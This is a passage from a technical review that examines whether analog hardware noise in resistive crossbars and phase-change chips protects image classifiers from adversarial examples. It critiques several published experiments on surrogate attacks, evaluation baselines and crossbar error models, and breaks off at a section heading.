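Let pᵢ be the probability that the noisy target classifies adversarial image i correctly on a single pass. Accuracy averaged over many passes estimates the mean of the pᵢ, which is the right figure if the attacker gets one try.

Many attackers get more. If one wrong answer is enough, the relevant measure is the worst of k passes, which counts an image as correct only if the target is right every time. When the noise is independent from pass to pass, this equals

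> the mean of pᵢᵏ over all images.

An attack that succeeds 40% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries. The attacker doesn't need to see the target's replies or adjust the example, so sending the same file five times will usually beat a filter that must stop every copy. If the target is a door that locks after one failed attempt, the single-pass figure of 40% applies because the attacker gets only one try.

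Mean accuracy alone cannot predict how well the protection holds up over repeated passes. Suppose adversarial accuracy is 60%. If the target has a 60% chance of classifying each image correctly on each pass, worst-of-five accuracy is about 8%. If it always gets the same 600 of 1,000 images right and the other 400 wrong, worst-of-five accuracy is still 60%. Researchers therefore need to report how often the answer changes for each image, or give the worst-of-k accuracy for several values of k. Lammie and co-authors ran each random system ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the success rate. Those figures describe the success rate over the whole test set, which can stay steady even when many individual answers change.

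In the invented test, suppose the noisy target always gets 240 adversarial images right, never gets 480 right, and gets the other 280 right half the time. The expected number of correct answers is still 380. The noise-free copy gets the same 300 right every time.

| Tries allowed | Images the noisy target always gets right | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 8.0 points |
| 2 | 310 | 1.0 point |
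| 3 | 275 | −2.5 points |
| 5 | 249 | −5.1 points |

An attacker who can submit the same image enough times will succeed on any image that the target sometimes misclassifies. Noise then protects only the images whose classification it corrects on every pass, or nearly every pass.

If a chip's deviation is fixed, resubmitting an example to the same chip doesn't help the attacker, because the answer stays the same, but an attacker who can reach several chips gets a new draw from each. If the operator takes a majority vote over 20 passes, those 20 passes count as one try, and the test must also use 20 passes per try.

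### The comparison the question needs

To isolate the effect of noise at inference, the researcher tests the noisy target and its noise-free copy on the same files. The files should come from three sources, because a gain means something different for each.

| Attack crafted on | What the attacker lacks | What a robustness gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained surrogates | The target's weights and its noise | Noise protects against attacks from other models |
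| The noise-free copy | Only the noise | Noise disrupts attacks tuned to the exact weights |
| Another noisy device running the same weights | Only the errors of this particular device | The target resists attacks tuned to a similar device better than exact hardware does |

Only the first row answers the main question. The second shows whether the noise is strong enough to disrupt any attack. A gain there but not in the first row would mean that the noise disrupts some attacks, but not those crafted on other models. The third row also requires measuring the attack's success on the device where it was crafted. Without that figure, a failed attack could mean either that the examples were specific to that device or that poor gradients during crafting made them weak.

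In their main experiment, Lammie and co-authors attacked each digital system with examples crafted on that same system, and the physical chip with examples crafted on a statistical model of the chip. Each system therefore received different adversarial inputs, so differences between their results may reflect both noise changing the answers and noise making the attack harder to craft. They crafted none of the attacks on an independently trained surrogate, and did not design the experiment to measure that kind of transfer.

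The fourth set of inputs is a control, made by moving each pixel of the same images up or down by ε at random. If the noisy target makes many mistakes on these, some of its errors on adversarial images come from ordinary distortion. If adversarial images cause no more mistakes than the control images, the crafted direction of the perturbation has no added effect on the target. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test, which added Gaussian noise of a chosen L₂ size to each of 1,000 images 20 times and counted how many predictions changed. On CIFAR-10, with noise of size 2.5, 87.9% of the most stable defence's predictions stayed the same, compared with 70% or fewer for several others.

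The test also needs enough images to detect a small gain. In the invented test, noise corrected 110 answers and spoiled 30, so the 8-point gain has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the true gain were one point, as the margin argument suggests for many surrogate attacks, that test would be too small to distinguish it from zero. With 10,000 images and the same rate of changed answers, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points.

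A convincing test needs several devices and several training runs of both the target and the surrogate, each run with a different random seed (the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training data). An unusually weak surrogate or an unusually good chip shifts the results for all the images together, so testing more images does not correct for it. More passes on one chip do not help either, because its fixed deviation stays the same.

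### How strong the surrogate attack should be

Because a weak attack makes any defence look good, in 2018 Ge and co-authors proposed a stricter test in which the attacker knows how the target was trained but not its weights. They trained 16 models for each of nine schemes, with and without defences, on three small-image datasets. For the transfer tests, they trained each surrogate on a random half of the data. They used the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, so an example succeeded only if the target gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted.

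They compared three strategies. In the simplest, the attacker crafted examples on one model at a time, using four of the 16, and tested them on the other 12. In the second, the attacker crafted each example on eight models at once by minimising the sum of their losses. The strongest strategy also filtered these examples. Each of the remaining eight models took a turn as the target, and the attacker kept an example only if it fooled at least five of the other seven. At equal distortion, examples crafted on eight models transferred much more often than those crafted on one, and the filter raised the transfer rate further.

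Fooling several models at once requires a larger change to the image. For undefended CIFAR-10 models, the average L₂ size of the change was 0.17 for one model and 0.25 for eight. Ge and co-authors therefore ran the attack with several values of the confidence margin κ and compared examples of similar L₂ size. They also tuned each defence to give similar clean accuracy, which matters just as much when testing hardware noise. Their defence, Random Spiking, replaces the outputs of some units with random values during training, so its results cannot be attributed to noise at inference.

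If only 100 of 1,000 attempted examples pass the filter and 90 of those fool the target, the transfer rate is 90%, but the attacker has working examples for only 9% of the images. Both numbers are useful. The filter should also reduce any protection from hardware noise, because an example that fools most of seven unseen models probably lies well past the decision boundary in many of them.

The surrogate also has to suit the target. Djilani and co-authors tested nine transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. LGV, one of the strongest attacks, succeeded on roughly 90% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 but on under 3% against an adversarially trained one. In another experiment, they replaced an ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture. This raised the success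 rate of the GHOST attack, which varies the surrogate's internal connections, from 0.53% to 8.16% against a robust Swin-L, but lowered it from 49.36% to 17.95% against the ordinary ResNet-50.

Tests of a noisy target should therefore use surrogates with different degrees of robustness, including some trained the same way as the target. This applies especially to analog chips, whose weights often come from training with simulated noise. A mismatched surrogate may produce almost no successful attacks for the noise to undo. Qin and Vucinic's test on handwritten digits came close to this, since the noise could have improved the result by at most 2.6 points.

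White-box results cannot replace a transfer test. Djilani and co-authors found that a defence combining an ordinary network with a robust one ranked second in their selection against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much lower-ranked networks. Their explanation is that the ordinary network resembles the surrogates attackers usually use.

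The transfer rate also depends on the perturbation budget. Wang and co-authors crafted examples on a single ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on three other ordinary networks, using 500 images that all the networks classified correctly. With a budget of 16/255, the best attack fooled the targets on 71.9% of images on average. At 4/255 it fooled them on only 14.3%, although it still fooled the surrogate on 96.4%. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong answer at 16/255, the best average success rate on the targets was 11.7%.

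They argue that large budgets exaggerate transfer because a heavily distorted image may confuse any model. That is a good reason to test at 4/255, but the drop in transfer at that budget does not prove their argument, since a smaller budget also weakens attacks that transfer for other reasons. Plain PGD with the same 16/255 budget fooled the targets on only 6.2% of images, so perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation. Random perturbations at both budgets would show how much distortion alone contributes.

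Their abstract also reports an average transfer success of 80.4% at 4/255, but this is for transfer between purifiers. Purifiers are programs that filter or denoise an image before classification, some of them using random steps. Wang and co-authors crafted the attack through one purifier and tested it on others, keeping the same classifier behind all of them to isolate the purifier's effect. Because the attacker had the target classifier's exact weights, the figure does not measure transfer between independently trained models.

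### What a different model already blocks

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measures how often adversarial examples transfer between models when there is no noise. It studies Magika, a neural network that Google used in Gmail to identify file types and send each attachment to the right malware scanner. An attacker who changes a few bytes can make Magika mistake the file's type, so that the wrong scanner examines it. When the attacker had Magika's weights, changing 10 bytes succeeded in 90% of cases. Examples crafted on one model fooled another with the same architecture, trained on similar data but with a different random seed, only 35% of the time.

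Retraining alone therefore removed 55 points of the attack's success. Suppose the retrained model then ran on noisy hardware and the same surrogate attack succeeded 30% of the time. The correct baseline is the attack's 35% success rate on the noise-free copy of the retrained model, so the noise would have removed 5 points. Comparing with the original 90% would wrongly attribute the whole 60-point drop to the noise.

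This baseline depends on the attacker's effort. When Nasr and co-authors crafted examples on several retrained models at once, the success rate rose again, and with enough models it approached the rate of an attack using the target's own weights. Giving the target a different architecture made transfer harder, but using surrogates with varied architectures partly offset this. A noise defence tested against one surrogate may therefore seem strong mostly because that surrogate differs from the target, a difference that an attacker with more, and more varied, surrogates can overcome.

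The 55-point figure is not a reliable estimate for images, because file bytes are discrete and the attack changes a few of them by any amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. The effect in images can be even larger. In Wang and co-authors' test at 4/255, PGD examples always fooled the ResNet-50 they were crafted on, but fooled the other three networks on only 2.8% of images. On targets like these, even a perfect noise defence could lower the attack's success rate by no more than 2.8 points on average.

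## Resistive crossbars in simulation

In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues built surrogate models whose adversarial examples fooled a noise-free copy of the target on most images. They then tested those examples on the target running on simulated resistive crossbars, the grids of programmable resistors that many analog chips use for multiplication. Other groups working with simulated crossbars have crafted their attacks using the target's own weights. All of these results depend on which hardware errors the simulator includes.

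### How a crossbar multiplies

Each weight in a crossbar is the conductance (the inverse of resistance) of a small device where a row wire meets a column wire, and each input is the voltage on a row. By Ohm's law, the device at row i and column j passes a current VᵢGᵢⱼ. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents of all the devices on a column add up:

> Iⱼ = Σᵢ Vᵢ Gᵢⱼ.

If two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the devices connecting them to a column have conductances of 10 and 5 microsiemens, the column carries 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 microamperes. All the columns sum their currents at once, so the crossbar computes the whole matrix-vector product in a single step.

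Weights can be negative but conductances cannot. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, describe a common solution, which stores each weight w in a pair of devices with conductances

> G± = (G_off + G_on)/2 ± w · (G_on − G_off)/(2 · max|w|).

G_off and G_on are the lowest and highest conductances a device can reach. When the chip subtracts one device's current from the other's, the common term cancels and the difference is proportional to w.

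Most layers are too large for one crossbar and most weights are too precise for one device, so designers cut the matrix into tiles and each weight into groups of bits, which go on separate crossbars. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) simulates a design that splits each 16-bit weight into four groups of four bits. Converters digitise the current from every column and digital circuits combine the results, so analog errors enter at every tile of every layer.

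### Where the errors come from

The formula for Iⱼ assumes perfect wires. Suppose instead that a column's current drains through a shared resistance R. The current raises the voltage at the bottom of the column, so less voltage remains across each device. For n devices of conductance G, the output falls to

> Iⱼ = (Σᵢ Vᵢ G) / (1 + nGR).

Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) assume a sensing resistance R of 1 kΩ in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. At that resistance, a column of 64 devices at 100 kΩ each loses 39% of its current. The loss is 24% with 32 such devices, and 18% with 64 devices at 300 kΩ. Larger crossbars and more conductive devices therefore produce larger errors.

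This loss is the same fraction for every input, so the crossbar still multiplies by a matrix, but one slightly different from the one intended. The conductance of a real device also changes with the voltage across it, so the error depends on the input. Other errors are random. *RxNN* (2018), a crossbar simulator, includes unpredictable writes and manufacturing variation as well as the resistances, and its simulated errors lowered the accuracy of six large ImageNet networks by between 9.6% and 32%. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026) lists read noise, drift and write variation as the main errors of the memory devices themselves.

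| Source of error | Does it repeat from pass to pass? | Do chips of the same design share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance of wires, drivers and sensors | Yes | Largely |
| Nonlinear response of the devices | Yes, but it varies with the input | Largely |
| Write errors, manufacturing variation, stuck devices | Yes, until someone reprograms the chip or a device changes | No |
| Drift | Nearly, over short periods | Only in its general trend |
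| Read noise | No | No |

Engineers often summarise these errors in one number, the non-ideality factor (NF):

> NF = average of (I_ideal − I_actual) / I_ideal.

An NF of 0.26 means that the currents are on average 26% too low, so the factor measures how much the crossbar shrinks its outputs. It is a poor measure of fresh noise because errors of opposite sign cancel in the average. A chip with strong random noise centred on zero would have an NF close to zero.

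### What GENIEx simulates

Roy and Tao both used *GENIEx* (2020), a crossbar simulator designed to capture data-dependent errors that earlier analytical models missed. GENIEx is a small two-layer neural network that takes a crossbar's voltages and conductances and predicts the current that a detailed circuit simulation would give. Its developers trained it on the results of such simulations, which include the wire resistances and the nonlinear devices.

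Neither team describes a random term in the trained simulator, which returns the same current whenever it is given the same voltages and conductances. It therefore cannot reproduce noise that changes between passes, such as the thermal and shot noise that Tao and colleagues list among the errors of real crossbars. Neither team says so outright, but both evidently simulated a fixed deviation that depends on the input.

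Two simulated chips with the same crossbar and weights also make identical errors, so an attacker who buys a chip of the same design can reproduce them. Roy and colleagues mention differences between chips only as something that might hinder attackers further. These experiments therefore test repeatable distortion and provide almost no evidence about noise that changes with each inference.

### Attacks from surrogates and from the noise-free copy

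Roy and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They ran each network on three simulated crossbar designs: 64 by 64 devices with a resistance of 300 kΩ when fully on (NF 0.07), 32 by 32 at 100 kΩ (NF 0.14), and 64 by 64 at 100 kΩ (NF 0.26).

In the surrogate attack, the attacker sends images to the target's noise-free copy and records the logits. The attacker then trains three surrogates, a ResNet-10, a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-32, to reproduce those logits, and runs 30 steps of PGD against all three together. The surrogates have their own weights, but they learned from the target's logits and one of them has the target's architecture, so they probably resemble the target more than a model trained without access to it would.

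The table gives clean and adversarial accuracy in per cent. All the attacks in it are noise-unaware.

| Image set | Attack, and where the attacker crafted it | ε | Noise-free copy | NF 0.07 | NF 0.14 | NF 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | 92.44 | 90.35 | 90.42 | 88.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, surrogates | 4/255 | 18.91 | 17.15 | 26.60 | 30.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, noise-free copy | 1/255 | 19.64 | 17.56 | 46.12 | 54.98 |
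| CIFAR-10 | PGD, noise-free copy | 2/255 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 8.51 | 17.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, noise-free copy | 4/255 | 9.29 | 36.47 | 73.79 | 71.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | – | 71.42 | 63.89 | 62.44 | 55.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, surrogates | 4/255 | 9.88 | 8.03 | 11.95 | 12.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, noise-free copy | 1/255 | 5.78 | 6.53 | 24.22 | 28.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, noise-free copy | 2/255 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 4.55 | 8.27 |
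| CIFAR-100 | Square Attack, noise-free copy | 4/255 | 2.76 | 32.33 | 43.59 | 38.12 |

The NF 0.26 crossbar increased robustness against attacks from the surrogates by 11.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.71 points on CIFAR-100. It increased robustness against PGD examples from the noise-free copy, with ε = 1/255, by 35.34 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.69 points on CIFAR-100.

The surrogate attack had four times the budget of the attack from the noise-free copy, but on CIFAR-10 the two did almost equal damage, leaving the copy with 18.91% and 19.64% accuracy. The crossbar's gain against the surrogates there was about a third of its gain against attacks from the copy. On CIFAR-100 it was about an eighth, although the attack from the copy was more damaging there. The order reverses at equal budgets. Roy and co-authors report that when the attacker uses the copy with a budget above 2/255, accuracy collapses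 on the crossbars too, so at 4/255 the crossbars can improve accuracy only against the surrogate attack.

The smaller gain under surrogate attacks at similar damage fits the margin argument, but 11.44 points is far more than the roughly one point in the flat model's surrogate examples. The flat model may be too crude. It also assumed a large difference between surrogate and target, whereas these surrogates imitated the target's scores. Finally, it treated the errors as unrelated to the input, but GENIEx's errors change with the image, so they may systematically counteract an attack. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

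Each gain comes from one trained target and one set of surrogates, which is a bigger source of uncertainty than sampling error. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is only about half a point for either gain. Both gains were also measured at 4/255, the budget where they peaked. Averaged over budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, the NF 0.26 crossbar gained 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.84 on CIFAR-100.

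The same crossbar reduced clean accuracy by 4.10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.94 points on CIFAR-100. By the break-even rule used earlier, the hardware raises overall accuracy only if surrogate attacks of this kind make up more than 26% of all inputs on CIFAR-10 and more than 85% on CIFAR-100.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much protection a crossbar gives. The NF 0.07 and NF 0.14 designs classified clean CIFAR-10 images almost equally well, at 90.35% and 90.42%. (The paper's table prints the second design's loss of 2.02 points as a gain.) Yet against the surrogates, the NF 0.07 design was 1.76 points less accurate than exact hardware, and the NF 0.14 design was 7.69 points more accurate. The NF 0.07 design also did slightly worse than exact hardware against the surrogates on CIFAR-100. It had the smallest errors, which is what engineers aim for, but gave no protection against surrogates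 on either dataset.

The largest gains came against the Square Attack, which Roy and co-authors class as black-box. In this version, the attacker queries the noise-free copy and gives the crossbar only the finished images. The crossbar therefore never interferes with the search, and the result is not evidence about surrogates either. Square Attack images tend to lie just past the copy's decision boundary, which would explain why even the NF 0.07 crossbar, which gave no protection against PGD on CIFAR-10, recovered 27 points against the Square Attack.

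The results were weakest on ImageNet. The NF 0.26 crossbar raised accuracy against PGD examples crafted on the noise-free copy from 0.40% to 10.30% at 1/255, but only from 0.10% to 0.50% at 2/255. Roy and co-authors report no surrogate attack on ImageNet.

### When the attacker can query the crossbar

Roy and colleagues also tested attackers who know that the target runs on a crossbar. In the surrogate attack, the attacker trains the same three surrogates on logits from a crossbar instead of from the noise-free copy. In the white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights. The attacker runs each forward pass on a crossbar and records the activations, but computes the derivatives as if the arithmetic were exact. The table shows the results when the attacker had the NF 0.26 crossbar and the target ran on each of the three designs.

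| Image set | Target's crossbar | Surrogates trained on the copy's logits | Surrogates trained on NF 0.26 logits | White-box PGD on the copy | White-box PGD with NF 0.26 in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NF 0.07 | 17.15% | 1.95% | 17.56% | 43.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | NF 0.14 | 26.60% | 1.45% | 46.12% | 31.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | NF 0.26 | 30.35% | 1.27% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | NF 0.07 | 8.03% | 8.54% | 6.53% | 28.21% |
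| CIFAR-100 | NF 0.14 | 11.95% | 2.74% | 24.22% | 10.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | NF 0.26 | 12.59% | 2.17% | 28.47% | 9.73% |

The surrogate attacks use a budget of 4/255 and the white-box attacks 1/255.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from surrogates that had learned from the crossbar cut its accuracy from 30.35% to 1.27%. The same examples cut accuracy on the NF 0.07 crossbar from 17.15% to 1.95%, even though that crossbar is close to exact and the attacker had learned the errors of a different one. Most of the extra accuracy loss on the NF 0.07 crossbar must therefore have come from surrogates that were better at attacking this network on any hardware, not from knowledge of the hardware's errors.

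The noise-free copy's accuracy on these new examples would settle the matter, but the paper's table doesn't include it. The table instead compares the crossbars' accuracy with the 18.91% that the copy kept against the old examples. If the copy would also have kept about 2% against the new ones, the NF 0.26 crossbar had no robustness gain left against the stronger surrogates. The 11.44 points would then be a gain against surrogates much weaker than the budget allowed. Roy and co-authors do not explain why surrogates trained on distorted scores attack nearly exact hardware so well.

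The CIFAR-100 results suggest the opposite. The new examples were no stronger against the NF 0.07 crossbar, whose accuracy rose slightly from 8.03% to 8.54%, but they cut the accuracy of the NF 0.26 crossbar from 12.59% to 2.17%. Knowledge of the errors probably explains this ten-point fall. With one training run for each image set, it is hard to tell which pattern is typical. Neither result favours the defender, because in both cases an attacker without the target's weights removed nearly all of the crossbar's accuracy by querying it.

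The white-box attacker with a matching crossbar did less well. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, the NF 0.26 crossbar kept 28.84% accuracy, compared with the copy's 19.64% under ordinary PGD. However, the attacker computed gradients without the errors included in the forward pass. GENIEx is a neural network, so an attacker who had it could have computed gradients through everything except the converters' rounding steps, and would probably have found stronger examples. On ImageNet the approximate gradients were enough, and accuracy fell from 10.30% to 0.80%.

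Roy and co-authors ran the Square Attack with the crossbar in the loop, but the slow simulation limited them to 30 queries per image, compared with 1,000 before. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack left the copy with 67.50% accuracy and the matching NF 0.14 crossbar with 66.60%. The crossbar no longer helped once the attacker queried it directly. However, the attack was weak everywhere with so few queries, so the test does not show how well a full search would do.

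### The wrong crossbar

Roy and co-authors conclude that when the attacker's crossbar has a different design from the target's, the attack can be less effective than one crafted with no crossbar model. Their example is the NF 0.07 target on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. According to their text, its accuracy was 0.60% against the noise-unaware attack and 43.45% against the attack crafted with the wrong crossbar.

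The 0.60% does not match the paper's table, which gives 17.56% for that case and lists 0.60% for ImageNet with the same crossbar and budget. With the correct number, the wrong crossbar still hurt the attacker, but by 26 points instead of 43.

The conclusion also does not hold for the NF 0.14 target. Crafting with the NF 0.26 crossbar lowered that target's accuracy from 46.12% to 31.78% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.22% to 10.86% on CIFAR-100, so crafting with the wrong crossbar worked much better than crafting with none. The attacker's crossbar can apparently be about twice as distorted as the target's and still be useful, but not when it is nearly four times as distorted. In the surrogate attacks on CIFAR-10, the mismatch hardly mattered. Keeping the crossbar design secret is therefore weak protection, because the attacker needs only a rough estimate of the size of its errors and can use the noise-unaware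 attack when that estimate is wrong.

### When a loss of clean accuracy looks like robustness

Bhattacharjee and Panda report that crossbars made networks 10 to 20 points more robust. They tested VGG8 on CIFAR-10 and VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, without retraining the networks for the hardware. Their simulator calculates how the wire, driver and sensing resistances alter each conductance, adds a normally distributed variation of 10%, and puts the altered weights back into the network. As they describe it, the resulting deviation is also fixed and, unlike GENIEx's errors, does not depend on the input.

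Their devices are also much more conductive than Roy's, with a lowest resistance of 20 kΩ. By the formula above, a column of 64 devices at that resistance would deliver about a quarter of its ideal current. When Bhattacharjee and Panda halved the lowest resistance, measured robustness rose. Raising the highest resistance made no difference, which makes sense because the most conductive devices carry most of the current.

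They compared three combinations: examples crafted and tested in software, examples crafted in software and tested on the crossbar, and examples crafted and tested on the crossbar. They call the second combination black-box, but the attacker has the target's exact weights and lacks only the hardware errors. None of the attacks came from an independently trained surrogate model.

They measure adversarial loss, which is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy. The table gives it in percentage points for VGG8 under PGD on CIFAR-10.

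| Crafted on → tested on | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free copy → noise-free copy | 83.66 | 83.97 | 86.88 |
| Noise-free copy → 16×16 crossbar | 74.79 | 75.29 | 78.41 |
| 16×16 crossbar → 16×16 crossbar | 71.78 | 71.97 | 73.92 |
| Noise-free copy → 64×64 crossbar | 70.28 | 70.58 | 72.40 |
| 64×64 crossbar → 64×64 crossbar | 67.92 | 67.38 | 71.06 |

Bhattacharjee and Panda interpret the smaller adversarial losses on crossbars as robustness, and conclude that larger crossbars are more robust. But adversarial loss is the drop in accuracy from clean to attacked images, so it can also shrink because clean accuracy falls. Suppose a network classifies 88% of clean images and 3% of attacked ones correctly in software, and 75% and 2% on a chip. Its adversarial loss falls from 85 to 73 points, an apparent gain of 12 points, although the chip does worse on both kinds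 of image. PGD usually drives the accuracy of an undefended network close to zero, so the adversarial loss here may be nearly equal to the clean accuracy.

That explanation fits the effect of crossbar size just as well as theirs does. They found that clean accuracy falls further on larger crossbars, which by itself would produce smaller adversarial losses. Separating the two explanations requires the clean accuracies, most of which appear only as bars in a chart. Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, reprint several of the same crossbar results, so the later paper does not independently confirm them.

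Comparisons between two attacks on the same crossbar don't have this problem, because both start from the same clean accuracy. At 2/255, examples crafted on the 16 by 16 crossbar left it about 3 points more accurate than examples crafted on the noise-free copy, and on CIFAR-100 with VGG16 the difference was about 7 points. So the attacker did worse with the correct model of the hardware than without it. Since an attacker who knows the hardware can always use examples from the noise-free copy instead, the worse result must come from a poor search for examples on the crossbar.

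Bhattacharjee and Panda attribute the robustness to gradient obfuscation, in which hardware errors spoil the gradients an attacker needs. This might explain why attacks crafted on the crossbar were weak. But it cannot explain any protection against examples crafted on the noise-free copy or on surrogates, and neither can the noisy gradients that Däubener and Fischer studied.

### Adversarially trained networks

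Networks that need to resist attacks are normally trained on data that includes adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. Tao and colleagues tested whether crossbars add any protection to such networks. They trained two ResNets on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. Each had an ordinary version and four adversarially trained versions, one at each training budget of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. They ran every version on the NF 0.14 and NF 0.26 crossbars with GENIEx.

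Adversarially trained networks lost more clean accuracy on the analog hardware than ordinary ones. On the NF 0.14 crossbar, the average loss was 3.4 points for ordinary networks and 6.2 for adversarially trained ones. On the NF 0.26 crossbar, it was 6.4 and 10.3 points. Tao and co-authors describe this as a doubling, which slightly overstates the difference, since the ratios are 1.8 and 1.6. The largest loss was 20.12 points, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 4/255.

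To find out why, they compared each layer's output on the crossbar, Z_analog, with its output on exact hardware, Z_digital. One measure of the error was noise sensitivity,

> NS = Σ ‖Z_digital − Z_analog‖² / ‖Z_digital‖²,

summed over 1,000 images. In the later layers, it was higher for the adversarially trained networks. The signal-to-noise ratio was correspondingly lower. These layers are closest to the final decision, so errors there have little chance to fade.

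They then computed four quantities from an earlier theory of noise stability, on exact hardware:

- The layer cushion is the largest number μ for which ‖A·φ(x)‖ ≥ μ‖A‖‖φ(x)‖ on every test image, where A is the layer's matrix and φ(x) is its input after the activation function. A small cushion means that the layer passes some real inputs on weakly compared with random noise. It was smaller in the later layers of the adversarially trained networks.
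- The interlayer cushion extends this idea across several layers. For the last two convolutional layers of a CIFAR-100 network, its mean was 0.1325 with ordinary training and 0.1304 with adversarial training.
- Activation contraction is the most by which the activation function shrinks a layer's output. It was lower in the adversarially trained networks, which Tao and co-authors interpret as a failure to filter out noise.
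- Interlayer smoothness measures how close the later layers stay to a linear approximation when noise enters. It was much greater in the ordinary network.

The evidence from these quantities is uneven. The interlayer cushion differs by less than 2%, which is unlikely to explain a much larger loss of accuracy. An activation function that preserves more noise also preserves more signal, so lower contraction could help as easily as hurt. The direct measurements of layer errors are more convincing. Tao and co-authors link these measurements to the idea that adversarial training ends in a sharply curved region of the loss, where a small change in the weights has a large effect.

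The attacks in this study came from the noise-free copy. The table shows the smaller network's adversarial accuracy on each image set under 50-step PGD, along with its robustness gain on the NF 0.26 crossbar.

| Image set | Training budget | Attack budget | Noise-free copy | NF 0.26 crossbar | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2/255 | 69.42% | 66.26% | −3.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16.20% | 27.79% | +11.59 |
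| CIFAR-10 | 6/255 | 2/255 | 67.25% | 62.88% | −4.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 37.69% | 42.20% | +4.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 2/255 | 42.52% | 37.06% | −5.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 7.73% | 14.52% | +6.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6/255 | 2/255 | 41.39% | 29.46% | −11.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 20.12% | 18.21% | −1.91 |

Tao and co-authors conclude that the crossbar helps once the attack budget exceeds the training budget. Most of their results fit this, but in the last row the attack exceeds the training budget and the crossbar still lowers accuracy by nearly two points. They explain that the network treats attacks within the training budget like ordinary training images, so only the loss of precision matters. The margin argument is similar but doesn't give the training budget a special role. If a network still classifies most attacked images correctly, the crossbar has more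 correct answers to change than wrong answers to fix.

This matters for surrogates because ordinary ones rarely do much damage to an adversarially trained target, as Djilani and colleagues found. Such a target resembles the networks in the rows where the attack budget is 2/255, so a crossbar would lower its adversarial accuracy if surrogate attacks behave like attacks from the copy in this respect. Tao and co-authors did not test surrogates, but in Qin and Vucinic's surrogate test, the strongest simulated noise lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

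The crossbar's errors evidently have a different effect from random noise. When Tao and co-authors replaced them with Gaussian noise of matching size, the gain was about half as large.

### Training for faulty devices

Joksas and colleagues studied a different fixed deviation, devices that stick in the off state. They simulated a small network with 32 hidden units on the Fashion-MNIST clothing images and attacked it with FGSM examples crafted on an ideal version. With 10% or 20% of the devices stuck, the network was less accurate on clean images than the ideal version. This gap closed as the attack grew stronger. The faulty network therefore lost less of its clean accuracy, but Joksas and colleagues do not claim that it was more accurate under attack than the ideal one.

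The improvement came from nonideality-aware training, a form of hardware-aware training. At each training step, Joksas and co-authors switched off a new random 20% of the devices, so that the network learned to cope with faults in any position. A network trained this way was more accurate on faulty hardware, both with and without an attack. The fault rate in training did not have to match the rate in the hardware exactly. When 10% of the devices were stuck, a network trained for 20% did better than one trained for 10%.

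They favor the explanation that random faults during training act as noise injection, which keeps the network from depending too much on any one connection. They report no results for the retrained network without noise, so the benefit may come entirely from the retrained weights. Part of the improvement under attack may also be ordinary accuracy that the training restored. The experiment supports training with the hardware's faults, but it doesn't show that the faults protect the network at inference.

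They also point out that reprogramming a memristive chip often requires special equipment, so a recall might be the only remedy for a weakness found after sale. This is a problem for any defence that depends on a fixed deviation, because the operator may have no practical way to change the deviation once an attacker has learned it.

Crossbar research from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to include another test with independently trained surrogates. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, which is about reliability, warns that rare combinations of small device variations can cause a massive loss of accuracy, hidden by averages over many simulated chips. The same could happen with adversarial accuracy, so even if crossbars gave some protection on average, an attacker with access to several chips could look for the least protected one.

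## Physical analog devices: a phase-change memory chip and an optical co-processor

The crossbar simulations modelled errors that repeat from pass to pass, but physical chips also have noise that changes each time. Lammie and colleagues measured how well adversarial examples work on such a chip, although they crafted the examples using the target's own weights. In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021), Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues used a separately trained network to attack a target that contains a physical optical component. That component applies a fixed transformation, so their experiment tests unusual hardware more than noise.

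### The phase-change memory chip

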